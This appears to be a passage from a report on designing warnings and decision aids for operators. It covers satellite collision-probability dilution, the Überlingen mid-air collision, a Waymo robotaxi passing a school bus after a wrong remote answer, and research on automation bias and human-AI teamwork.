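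For a fixed miss distance, the probability peaks at $s = d/\sqrt{2}$, which is 141 metres in the example. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, describe how a typical alert passes through this peak. Operators usually learn of a close approach seven to ten days ahead, when the uncertainty is large and the probability low. As tracking improves, the probability rises to its peak and then drops sharply, unless the objects are going to collide. In the example, it could increase more than seventyfold, from 0.000012 to 0.00092, without either object changing course. An operator who takes this rise to mean growing danger has misread it, because the danger already existed and the earlier data were too poor to reveal it.

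The formula assumes that the objects pass each other quickly and in nearly straight lines, and that their position errors are bell-shaped, independent and equally large in every direction. It treats both objects as spheres and ignores uncertainty about their speeds. It also treats the probability as evenly spread across the small circle in which a collision would happen, which, according to Pavanello and colleagues, requires an uncertainty at least ten times the combined radius. The 50-metre case does not meet this condition, because 50 metres is only five times that radius. A full calculation gives a collision probability of 0.0000072 instead of 0.0000067, which does not change the decision.

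A wrong value of $s$ matters more. Hejduk and Snow mention questionable tracking and poor space weather forecasts, which add errors that the stated uncertainty does not fully include. An operator may then see a probability that looks robust but is wrong.

### The argument over false confidence

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argue that dilution makes collision probability unsafe as a measure of risk. If the uncertainty is ten times the combined radius, the calculation always gives at least 99.5 per cent confidence that the satellites will miss, even when they are heading straight for each other. Balch and colleagues say that larger uncertainties are normal.

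A low threshold only partly solves the problem. At the time, NASA's team for assessing such encounters treated probabilities above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated how often a head-on collision would exceed that threshold. With an uncertainty of ten times the combined radius, the rate is 91.2 per cent. It falls to 64.8 per cent at 20 times the radius and to zero beyond about 34 times, because even a predicted direct hit then has a probability below the threshold.

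The same limit applies in the example, where a threshold of 0.0001 and a combined radius of 10 metres mean that no prediction can trigger a manoeuvre once the uncertainty exceeds 707 metres. SpaceX's threshold of 0.00001 only raises that limit to about 2,240 metres.

Balch and colleagues trace the fault to the rule that the probabilities of a collision and a miss must add up to one. When poor data give little reason to believe in a collision, the rule turns that into strong belief in a miss. Their theorem shows that almost any probability calculated this way has the same problem. One can always draw a small enough region around the true position that nearly all the probability falls outside it. The false statement "the true position is outside this region" will then nearly always receive a high probability. Regions this small do not matter for most purposes, but two satellites on a collision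 course occupy such a region.

As an alternative, Balch and colleagues propose drawing an ellipsoid around each satellite's predicted position, large enough to contain its true position with a chosen confidence, and acting if the ellipsoids overlap. If the errors are normally distributed and the stated uncertainties are correct, ellipsoids of four standard deviations would miss at most 0.227 per cent of real collisions. An overlap means only that the data have not ruled out a collision, and Balch and colleagues expect sensible operators to collect more data before moving a satellite if time allows.

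This approach produces many false alarms. If both satellites in the example contribute equally to the uncertainty, their ellipsoids overlap in all three cases, including the one with good data. They separate only when the combined uncertainty falls below about 34 metres, where the collision probability is already roughly one in a billion.

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agree that the usual calculation misleads but propose a different remedy. For each possible true distance, they calculate how often the measured distance would be at least as large as the one observed. They tested this method by simulating two satellites that only just collide. It wrongly gave more than 95 per cent confidence in a miss in 5 per cent of the data sets, however poor the data were, while the usual method did so more often as the data got worse.

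In the example, Cunen and colleagues' method gives a confidence in collision of about 0.0004 when the uncertainty is 50 metres, 0.37 when it is 141 metres and 0.995 when it is 2,000 metres, so it separates the two cases that looked alike. But an operator who saw "confidence in collision: 99.5%" would probably expect a crash, when the figure means only that the data give almost no evidence against one. The method fixes a statistical problem, but a designer who displayed its figure without explanation would create a new misreading.

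Hejduk and his co-authors reply from experience of running such a service for NASA. They accept that a diluted probability does not guarantee safety, but they would still treat it like any other probability when deciding whether to move a satellite. A manoeuvre uses fuel, interrupts the satellite's work and can fail. If the data are poor, the operator also cannot be sure that the new orbit is safer than the old one. NASA's team therefore presumes a miss unless there is good evidence of a collision, which it now defines as a probability above 0.0001.

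Hejduk and Snow add that operators already face far larger unknowns. In a NASA simulation of debris in low Earth orbit, about 92 per cent of the objects big enough to disable a satellite were too small to track. They ask why an operator should make large manoeuvres because of doubtful data about one object when nobody can do anything about the untracked ones. However, an operator can often request more tracking of an object that has already caused an alert, so the comparison is a better argument for not manoeuvring than for doing nothing at all.

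Much of the disagreement arises because people use the collision probability to answer two different questions. The first is how many alerts like this end in a collision, and for poorly tracked objects very few do. The second is whether the probability would reveal a coming collision, and one diluted by poor tracking would not. The probability is open to doubt even as an answer to the first question. Morris, Hejduk and Newman concede in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that adding up these probabilities may not give the true long-term collision rate, because the calculation contains a questionable hidden assumption.

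The dispute matters less for display design than it might seem, because both sides agree that a low collision probability based on poor data does not show that a satellite is safe. The screen should therefore distinguish it from a low probability based on good data.

### Six analysts and the same 30 events

People who work with these figures every day also disagree about what to do with them. For their 2025 paper *Comparative Analysis of Collision Avoidance Decision-Making Across Organizations*, Ravi, Frueh and colleagues gave 30 close approaches to six analysts from five organisations: the European Space Agency, the German Aerospace Center, the Korea Aerospace Research Institute and the companies GMV and HawkEye 360.

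For each event, the analysts received the series of standard alert messages and a summary of how the miss distance, collision probability and uncertainties had changed between messages. They had to choose "go" (manoeuvre) or "no-go" based on the last message, at least a day and a half before the closest approach, and assume that the other object could not move. The researchers had adapted real events to make them harder, with many collision probabilities close to 0.0001.

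The six analysts made 17, 14, 11, 9, 5 and 1 "go" decisions. All six agreed on only three events. The analyst with a single "go" used a probability threshold of 0.001, ten times the usual one, which explains part of the spread. The other five analysts' counts still ranged from 5 to 17.

Agreement between pairs of analysts ranged from 37 to 87 per cent, but some agreement would occur by chance. The analysts in the pair with 87 per cent agreement chose "no-go" 25 and 29 times, so they would have agreed on about 81 per cent of events by chance. Those in the pair with 37 per cent agreement chose "go" 14 and 11 times, which would have produced about 51 per cent agreement by chance. The counts also imply that the analyst most willing to manoeuvre would not have done so in the only event where the least willing analyst would have.

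The analysts tended to agree more on events that most of them considered easy or uncritical. They differed most when the data were poor or unstable. One analyst gave high uncertainty as a reason not to move. Another would move if the probability was near the threshold and the uncertainty along the orbit was large, or if better data might raise the probability. A third also counted a possible rise as a reason to move, but declined when the probability was highly diluted, because avoiding such a large region of uncertainty would use too much fuel. Sudden jumps in probability made one analyst more likely to act, while others wanted to see a stable trend first.

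The analysts followed different policies, so their different decisions don't show that anyone misread the data. Nobody knows which decisions were right, because the events had no known outcome. Ravi and colleagues gave everyone the same information, so their study cannot show whether a different display would have brought the decisions closer together. It does show that displaying a probability and its uncertainty is not enough to settle what to do. An organisation has to agree on how to treat diluted events before its designers can word the message.

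Ravi and colleagues then wrote rules to imitate each analyst and tested them on 1,600 simulated events, half of which ended with the objects passing within 50 metres of each other. The rules caught between 28 and 51 per cent of these close passes. Because the rules came from only 30 decisions, the result is a poor measure of the analysts' skill, but it is another reason not to treat "below the threshold" as "safe" a day and a half in advance.

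### Numbers, words, ranges and maps

A single number suits a decision with a fixed threshold, because the operator can compare the two at a glance. Writing "1 in 80,000" instead of 0.000012 saves the reader from counting zeros, but it does not reveal why the number is low. One remedy is to show a second number. Satcat's *Recommendations*, the documentation of a commercial service for satellite operators, describes a system that also uses the maximum probability, which is the highest value that any amount of uncertainty could produce for the same predicted miss. In the example, this is

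$$P_{max} = \frac{R^2}{e\,d^2} = \frac{10^2}{2.718 \times 200^2} \approx 0.00092,$$

well above the threshold. Satcat labels a probability "Diluted" where that applies and reports the maximum beside it. The maximum is still only as good as the predicted miss distance. With an uncertainty of 2,000 metres, the next prediction could easily be 1,500 metres instead of 200, and the maximum would then drop to 0.000016.

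Worded labels can separate the risk from the quality of the data. Satcat shows "Plan Mitigation" only if the risk is high and the data are good enough to act on. Otherwise it may show "Wait for Update" or a request for more tracking, and if essential data are missing it shows "No Recommendation". This division is sensible, but the documentation reports no tests with users, and a hurried operator could easily confuse two of the labels. "No Action" means that the system has assessed the alert and does not suggest a manoeuvre, while "No Recommendation" means that it could not assess the alert. Replacing "No Recommendation" with "Cannot assess: data missing" would make the two harder to confuse.

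Giving the distance as a range shows when the data are poor, without special vocabulary. A circle with a radius of 2.45 standard deviations around the predicted position contains 95 per cent of the possible errors. If the standard deviation is 50 metres, every point in that circle lies between about 80 and 320 metres from the other object. If it is 2,000 metres, the range is from 0 to 5,100 metres, which nobody is likely to read as proof of a safe pass. However, the evidence for ranges is statistical. Cunen and colleagues showed that some intervals contain the true distance more reliably than others. They did not show that operators understand these intervals or make better decisions with them.

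An area on a map shows the same information in space, as the ellipsoids of Balch and colleagues do. It also shows direction, which a range leaves out, so a ship's officer could see which side of another vessel offers more room. Officers might well like such a map, but Madsen and colleagues had mixed results with popular display layers, which is a reason to test it first. The outline can also mislead readers, who may take an overlap as a predicted collision or treat the line as a boundary between danger and safety, when the designer could have drawn it at two standard deviations or at four.

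Given how little testing there has been with operators, a designer's best choice is probably to combine a decision in words with a range, and to add the probability where the organisation has a threshold for it. The three cases in the example might then read:

| Uncertainty | Message |
|---|---|
| 50 m | "No manoeuvre needed. Predicted miss 200 m, likely range 80 to 320 m." |
| 141 m | "Plan a manoeuvre. Predicted miss 200 m, likely range 0 to 550 m. Collision probability 1 in 1,100, limit 1 in 10,000." |
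| 2,000 m | "Cannot tell whether this pass is safe. Predicted miss 200 m, likely range 0 to 5,100 m. More tracking requested. Decide by 18:00 Thursday." |

The deadline in the last message matters because "cannot tell" does not give the operator an action to take, and if the operator does nothing, the satellite stays in its present orbit. Satellite operators often have days to get better data, but a ship's officer may have only a few minutes, and the ships keep closing while he waits. A planner that cannot assess an encounter at sea should therefore also propose a safe interim action, such as slowing down early, and show which vessel the uncertainty is about so the officer knows where to look.

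## Settling who decides and checking that messages are understood

An operator can read an instruction correctly, know how far to trust it, and still get an order from someone else to do the opposite. In other cases the machine needs an answer from a person and gets a wrong one or none. Better labels help only a little with these failures. Whoever sets up the system has to decide beforehand whose instruction takes priority, what the machine does with a doubtful answer, and what it does when nobody replies.

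### Two opposite orders over Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M carrying 60 passengers from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft bound for Brussels were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed almost at right angles. One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft while his colleague rested, a practice their employer had allowed on night shifts for years. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the last 50 seconds from the flight recorders, TCAS data and radio recordings.

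| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic" in both cockpits |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts to tell the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev "Climb, climb" and the Boeing "Descend, descend"; the Tupolev's pilot pushes the controls forward |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's pilot begins to descend |
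| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb"; the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 21:35:02 | The Tupolev's pilot pulls back, and the descent stops getting steeper |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order, and the instructor acknowledges it at once |
| 21:35:05 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes forward again |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
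| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

The Tupolev's crew read the advisory correctly. The copilot repeated it correctly within three seconds, and again when TCAS strengthened it. But the instructor had already told the pilot to descend while the controller was still speaking, so the advisory contradicted a manoeuvre that the crew had begun. The copilot also had no official function on this flight and sat behind the pilots. The airline's documents named the pilot in the left-hand seat as commander, while the aviation ministry's named the instructor in the right-hand seat. The investigators considered the instructor to be the commander.

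Either order alone would probably have kept the aircraft apart. Each aircraft descended 1,110 feet in the 36 seconds after the advisories. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed several hundred feet below it. The gap would have been even larger if both crews had followed TCAS.

Nobody on the Tupolev acknowledged the controller's first order, which may have made things worse because he had no spoken confirmation that the crew was complying. He repeated the order one second after the pilot started to pull back, and two seconds later the pilot pushed forward again. The recorders cannot show why the pilot changed his mind twice, but the timing suggests that the repeated order made him push forward again. The controller then said the other aircraft was at the Tupolev's two o'clock, to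 the right. The instructor asked where it was, and the copilot correctly answered that it was on the left.

The rules were little help to the crew. BFU found that the instructions on TCAS from international and national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. Albright (2012), a pilot who writes about accidents, notes that US rules were clear that pilots should follow TCAS over a controller, while the international rules did not address the conflict. There had already been a warning in January 2001, when a trainee controller's instruction contradicted a TCAS advisory over Japan and two airliners with 677 people on board missed each other by 35 feet, according to Albright.

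### The priority rule and its gaps

After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) made explicit that a pilot who receives a resolution advisory must follow it immediately, even if a controller has ordered something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once the pilot reports the advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

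The rule gives TCAS priority because of what it can do in the last half-minute before a possible collision. It updates the other aircraft's position about once a second and coordinates with that aircraft's TCAS to set which of the two will climb. The controller's radar data is older, and the controller doesn't know which manoeuvres the two systems have selected. This reasoning doesn't assume that machines generally have better judgement than people.

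However, a controller can only stop giving instructions if he knows about the advisory. At Überlingen, the controller repeated his order seven seconds after the advisories sounded, and Zurich received the first report of an advisory 16 seconds after that. The present rule would have required the Tupolev's crew to ignore his order, but it would not have prevented him from giving it. Some control centres now receive advisories automatically by data link, which shortens the delay but gives controllers another message to interpret.

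The rule also requires pilots to break a strong habit of obeying controllers when they may already be manoeuvring. Most do so, although the radar study of "Level off" advisories found many weak responses. TCAS can reverse an advisory if one crew flies the wrong way, and version 7.1 improved that function. But a reversal uses up seconds and gives both crews an order that contradicts the last one.

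Buyers should be careful about copying this rule for ships. A planner on one ship does not coordinate its proposals with the planner or officer on the other. If the two officers have agreed by radio how to pass, their agreement should therefore take priority over the planner's proposal. The officer also needs a way to enter the agreement into the planner, which will otherwise keep recommending manoeuvres that break it.

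### A wrong answer in Austin

The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how remote staff gave a driverless taxi the wrong advice.

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus was stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, so traffic in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus on the bus's side of the road. The Waymo car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

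Video confirms most of this sequence, and the answer was clearly wrong. It is still unknown why the agent gave it, and investigators have not determined a probable cause.

The wording of the question is one possible cause. The question covers both the kind of vehicle and the state of its signals, so a "No" could have several meanings that call for different actions.

| What "No" could mean | What the car should do |
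|---|---|
| The vehicle is not a school bus | Treat it as ordinary traffic |
| It is a school bus, but its signals are off | Pass with care |
| The agent cannot see any signals | Stay stopped and ask again |
| The agent is looking at a different vehicle | Stay stopped and mark the right one |

The software receives the same word in all four cases. But even if the question was badly worded, it had a correct answer, and an agent who saw the lights and the stop arms could easily have given it. The wording is therefore a weak explanation unless the agent also saw something misleading.

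The image could have been misleading. The car was facing east shortly after sunrise on a clear morning, so there may have been glare, and a still image can catch a flashing light between flashes. The stop arms should have been visible either way. These are guesses, since the NTSB has not described what was on the agent's screen.

Time pressure is also possible, although the car had already stopped and nothing required an answer within seconds. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, but the ratio doesn't measure workload, because agents only respond to requests and don't watch the cars continuously. Senator Edward J. Markey's office wrote to seven driverless vehicle companies, and its *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles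 ask for help.

Two other explanations raised by Markey's office look unlikely. One is that the agent had no US driving licence, but Waymo's agents without US licences work abroad, and this one was in Michigan. The other is that a slow connection delivered an outdated picture. The typical delay between a car and a US agent is 0.15 seconds each way, which would hardly matter with a bus that stood still while several vehicles drove past, though that particular connection could have had a much longer delay.

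### Should the car have obeyed?

Waymo describes remote assistance as advice that its driving system can use or reject. Markey's office believes the Austin case casts doubt on this. The system did fail to reject one wrong answer there, but the case does not show how it weighs answers in general or what its own sensors had detected at the time.

A rough calculation shows how much one answer ought to count. Let $A$ mean that the vehicle is a school bus with active signals. After a "No", the odds that $A$ is true are

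$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{No})}{P(\text{not } A \mid \text{No})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(\text{No} \mid A)}{P(\text{No} \mid \text{not } A)}.$$

If agents give the wrong answer 2 per cent of the time, whichever answer is correct, the last fraction is 0.02/0.98, so a "No" divides the odds by 49. The 2 per cent figure is invented because no company has published a real one.

| Chance of active signals, from the car's sensors | Chance after the agent answers "No" |
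|---|---|
| 90% | 16% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 5% | 0.1% |

If wrongly passing a loading bus is a thousand times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should move only when the chance of active signals is below about 0.1 per cent. One answer from a fairly reliable agent is enough to justify moving only if the chance based on sensor data was already below about 5 per cent. If the sensor data make it nearly certain that lights are flashing, the car should stay where it is, whatever the agent answers.

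A second agent would help less than the formula suggests. Two independent answers would each divide the odds by 49, but two people looking through the same camera dazzled by glare are likely to make the same mistake. The same problem arises if glare has affected both the car's own estimate and the agent's view.

However, there is a serious argument against letting the car overrule the answers it receives. The car asks for help because its software has failed to resolve the scene, so asking has little point if the car then rejects every answer that conflicts with its own classification. It could also block a road for a long time because it has mistaken a parked vehicle for a bus.

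The software has also made mistakes when remote staff were not involved. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo explained a series of earlier incidents in which its cars passed school buses. The cars were programmed to move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour, and some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November.

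Since both the software and the agent can be wrong, it is safer to let either of them keep the car stopped and to require approval from both before it passes. In January this would have stopped the car if its sensors had detected the signals. In the autumn the software would have had to request approval before moving off. This means extra work for remote staff and some needless waiting, usually until the bus leaves. If a vehicle still hasn't moved after a few minutes, the request can go to another agent, preferably with a new camera view.

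Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses after the update. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the Austin school district as saying that the 20th citation had been issued by 1 December, after the claimed fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator announced a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars on 9 November 2026, because most of the incidents had occurred after the company said the remedy was complete. The query will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

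A wrong answer from remote staff explains the passing on 12 January. The others may have had different causes, since the regulator has not yet established what caused them and the only fault Waymo has explained in detail was in the software. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a passing can lead to a citation only if a camera or police officer records it.

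### When nobody replies

An operator who does not reply may agree, may still be thinking, may not have seen the message or may have lost the connection. What the vehicle can safely do without a reply depends partly on whether it can stop. The car in Austin could have waited where it was for as long as necessary, but a ship or a satellite keeps moving towards the danger.

Under the veto arrangement in the deck officer students' simulator, silence counted as consent one to two minutes after the alert. If nobody is paying attention, this default is the better one when

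$$b < a,$$

where $a$ is the chance that the present course leads to a dangerously close pass, $b$ is the chance that the proposed manoeuvre does, and both outcomes are equally serious. For instance, if 30 per cent of alerts involve a real danger and 2 per cent of proposed manoeuvres create one, the ship should turn.

The designer should work out $b$ from all the planner's proposals, including those that officers vetoed. Attentive officers stop some bad proposals, so counting only the manoeuvres that ships carried out makes the planner look safer than it would be with nobody on the bridge.

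The length of the window is a compromise. The researchers chose one to two minutes because an earlier alert would rest on a less accurate forecast and so produce more false and missed alarms. If a planner expects a vessel to hold her course at 12 knots, but she turns 20 degrees just after the forecast, she will be 0.14 nautical miles from her predicted position after two minutes and 0.42 nautical miles after six. But a later alert leaves the ships less room. Two ships approaching head-on, each at 15 knots, get one nautical mile closer together in two minutes.

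The quickest student intervened after 15 seconds. Several who took over unnecessarily said they wanted the manoeuvre carried out as soon as possible, so some of them took control from a planner they agreed with. The interface gave them no way to approve the manoeuvre and start it before the window ended. A button for early approval would have let them turn at once while the planner kept steering, and it would have made it possible to distinguish approval from silence in the records.

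Taking over from the system can also be risky. In one encounter the experts considered the planner's decision acceptable, but five of the seven students intervened. Two of those interventions brought the ships dangerously close together, and interviews afterwards showed that the students had not noticed. The students all had at least two years' experience at sea, according to Madsen and colleagues. A system should therefore keep calculating after it hands over control and warn the officer if the new course leads to a close pass.

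Silence can also result from a problem with the remote connection. Several of the companies that Markey's office questioned said their vehicles are often designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling off the road, if they cannot contact remote staff in time. This is a sensible default where there is somewhere to pull over. The companies' average one-way delays range from about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, with a worst case of half a second at one company. Such delays matter a great deal to someone steering a car remotely, but when a stopped car is waiting for an answer, they matter much less than the several seconds a person needs to look at the picture and think.

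### Aeolus and the unanswered messages

In 2019 a missed message between two satellite operators left one of them unaware that the risk had risen. The US Air Force had warned that the European Space Agency's Aeolus satellite and one of SpaceX's Starlink satellites would pass close to each other on 2 September. ESA contacted the Starlink team on 28 August, and the team replied within a day that it had no plan to act at that point.

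On Thursday evening the collision probability passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000, and ESA prepared a manoeuvre to raise Aeolus by 350 metres. ESA told Gizmodo that it had shared its plans with SpaceX. SpaceX said that the two teams had last exchanged emails on 28 August, when the probability was about 1 in 50,000, and that a bug in its paging system had kept the on-call operator from seeing later messages. ESA made its final decision on Sunday. According to *SOS SOS SOS* (2019), a summary by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), the first thruster burn came at 10:14 on Monday, 48 minutes before the predicted close approach.

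The two accounts fit together better if the Starlink team's reply was reasonable when it was sent and later became out of date than if SpaceX simply refused to move, as some early reports suggested. From Thursday evening, the team's silence could mean either that it still did not intend to move or that it did not know the risk had increased. ESA assumed that Starlink would stay where it was and moved its own satellite, so the confusion did no harm. It could have done harm if ESA had expected Starlink to act, or if both operators had moved their satellites without telling each other.

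Two changes would have removed the doubt. The Starlink team could have put a limit on its answer, such as "No manoeuvre while the probability is below 1 in 10,000; we will review it above that." ESA could have required confirmation that its later messages had been received, and telephoned if none arrived within, say, two hours. The probability crossed the threshold more than three days before the close approach, so neither step would have delayed the manoeuvre.

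### Four safeguards and what they cost in time

For every pair of sources that can disagree, the operating rules should name the one to follow, and the screen should show who is in control now. For a ship under a veto arrangement, the status line might read "Planner steering. Turns to starboard in 40 seconds unless you stop it." This takes a second or two to read, guards against mode confusion, and saves time in a conflict. About six of the Tupolev crew's last 36 seconds passed between when they pointed out the contradiction and when they descended again. The chosen authority will sometimes be wrong, so the rule needs a narrow exception for obvious danger, and crews have to practise it.

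Designers should choose the safe default action separately for a missing reply and for a lost connection, because an operator who is present can still step in. The default adds no delay if a reply arrives early, but if none arrives, the system waits out the whole reply window before acting. A ship can recover some of that time by slowing down during the window, if there is room and the change in speed does not confuse the other vessel.

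Agents should be allowed to say they are unsure. The question in Austin would be safer as "Are the marked vehicle's red lights flashing or its stop arms out?", with the answers "Yes", "No" and "Cannot tell". The agent does not need to decide whether the vehicle is a school bus, so the question leaves that out. The car stays stopped unless the answer is a clear "No". Answering "Cannot tell" may delay the car by a few seconds for a second camera view, or by as long as the bus takes to load. To avoid blame, some agents may choose it too often, so the company should record how often each agent does and what the scene turned out to be.

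**Repeating the action back.** Pilots repeat a controller's clearance so that the controller can catch mistakes. An interface can do the same, but it should state the action it is about to take, because repeating "No" would not reveal a misunderstanding. After the agent's answer in Austin, the car could have displayed "I will now drive past this vehicle. Confirm?" An agent who had meant "I can't see any signals" could then have objected. Saying those eight words takes about three seconds, and reading them and pressing a button might take about as long. A ship's officer who tells the planner "Starboard to 010, passing astern of her" uses about four seconds of the one or two minutes available.

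| Situation | Time available | What fits |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS advisory | 15 to 35 seconds | A fixed authority; act first and report afterwards |
| Ship with a planner | One to two minutes | A status line, a default, and one repeat-back |
| Driverless car stopped at a bus | Until the bus leaves | A second view, a second agent, and a repeat-back |
| Satellite alert | Days | Confirmed receipt, a deadline, and a telephone call |

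Repeating back catches words that someone has misheard or misunderstood. It does not catch a false belief that both sides share, so an agent who was sure that the lights were off would have confirmed the car's plan. It also does not reveal a conflict that only one side knows about. The Tupolev's instructor understood the controller's second order and acknowledged it promptly, but the controller needed to hear about the TCAS advisory. Pilots now have a standard phrase for this, "Unable, TCAS RA", which takes about two seconds to say.

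## Helping people reject bad advice and accept good advice

Operators who understand the advice and know that the decision is theirs can still accept a bad manoeuvre or refuse a good one. Most research is about people accepting bad advice, but designers who guard only against that can easily make operators refuse more good advice.

### Why people follow advice they could have checked

Automation bias can lead an operator to act on wrong advice, or to overlook a danger because the machine gave no warning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people miss the signs of an error, assume the machine's judgement is better than their own, or take a mental shortcut.

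People are more likely to accept bad advice when checking or correcting it takes more work. The same report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. People who viewed AI more favourably were also less likely to correct them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer was easier than solving the task unaided. On a ship, the interface favours acceptance if the officer can accept a route with one tap but has to plot an alternative by hand.

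Time pressure may make the consequences of automation bias worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested AI advice in pathology with and without a countdown. The countdown did not make automation bias more frequent, but performance fell by more than time pressure alone seemed to explain. The researchers note that the countdown may not have reproduced pathologists' normal working conditions, because their time pressure usually comes from having many cases. The countdown is closer to what an officer faces when two ships are converging.

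The bias is less consistent among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. When experts did tasks close to their real jobs, the evidence was much weaker or absent. Results from students and online workers may therefore exaggerate the problem on a ship's bridge. But an officer who has used a planner for months without encountering an error has more reason to stop checking its advice than someone in a short experiment.

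A warning to "stay vigilant" does not make checking easier or tell the officer what to check. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) tested a stronger measure, training people about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced how often they followed wrong advice, but not how often they missed events that the automation had failed to report. Adding a second crew member reduced neither error. Training can therefore help officers reject bad advice, but it is a poor safeguard when the planner has not detected a vessel.

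### When a person improves on the planner

A person and a planner together may not do better than either alone, although buyers often assume they will. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that on average people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks. Working together tended to improve on both when people alone outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

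Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let $a$ be the proportion of encounters in which the planner's proposal is good. Let $c$ be the proportion of bad proposals that the operator replaces with a good manoeuvre, and let $r$ be the proportion of good proposals that the operator replaces with a bad one. The proportion of good joint decisions is

$$J = a(1-r) + (1-a)c,$$

which is higher than $a$ only if

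$$(1-a)c > ar.$$

Suppose an officer corrects 60 per cent of bad proposals and spoils 5 per cent of good ones.

| Good proposals from the planner | Gained by correcting bad ones | Lost by spoiling good ones | Good joint decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 4% | 88% |
| 95% | 3% | 4.75% | 93.25% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 4.95% | 94.65% |

The officer is equally skilled in all three rows but improves on only the weakest planner. He would improve on the best one only if he wrongly rejected fewer than 0.6 per cent of its good proposals. Incorrect rejection therefore matters more as planners improve. However, the formula gives equal weight to all errors, and an officer who causes several slightly awkward passes may still be worth having if he prevents one collision.

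Two of the experiments described earlier fit this pattern. In the ship simulation by Pharmer and colleagues, the aid was right in 75 per cent of the encounters that required a turn. Based on how often the students followed its advice, they were right in at most about 68 per cent, and that figure assumes that everyone who rejected a wrong recommendation then turned the right way.

The convoy planner, RoboLeader, was right 67 per cent of the time, but participants who saw its reasons without the ages of the reports chose correctly about 88 per cent of the time. They also had the commander's messages, whereas Pharmer's students were watching the same two ships as the aid. A person is most useful as a check when they have information that the planner lacks, such as what another officer has just said on the radio.

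The 2025 survey's finding about experts is a reason not to apply the meta-analysis average directly to professionals. But the finding is about automation bias and does not show that experts working with AI outperform the better of the two working alone.

### Four ways to support the operator's judgement

| Measure | How it should help | Time needed during an encounter |
|---|---|---|
| The operator chooses first | They have a plan of their own to compare with the advice | A few seconds for a simple choice, longer for a full route |
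| The system delays the advice | The operator looks at the traffic before the proposal can influence them | The length of the delay |
| The screen shows several options | The operator compares manoeuvres instead of approving one | Reading time for each option |
| Training includes planted errors | The operator learns to check and finds out what bad advice looks like | None, but it takes simulator time |

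Researchers call the first two measures cognitive forcing because they make people stop and think before accepting advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early test with AI advice, in which 199 participants made decisions about the nutrients in meals. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary displays of AI explanations. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was also greater for people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy thinking hard.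 The experiment is weak evidence about decisions in moving traffic, because the meals did not change while participants were thinking.

Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent. They failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition, who may need the most help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

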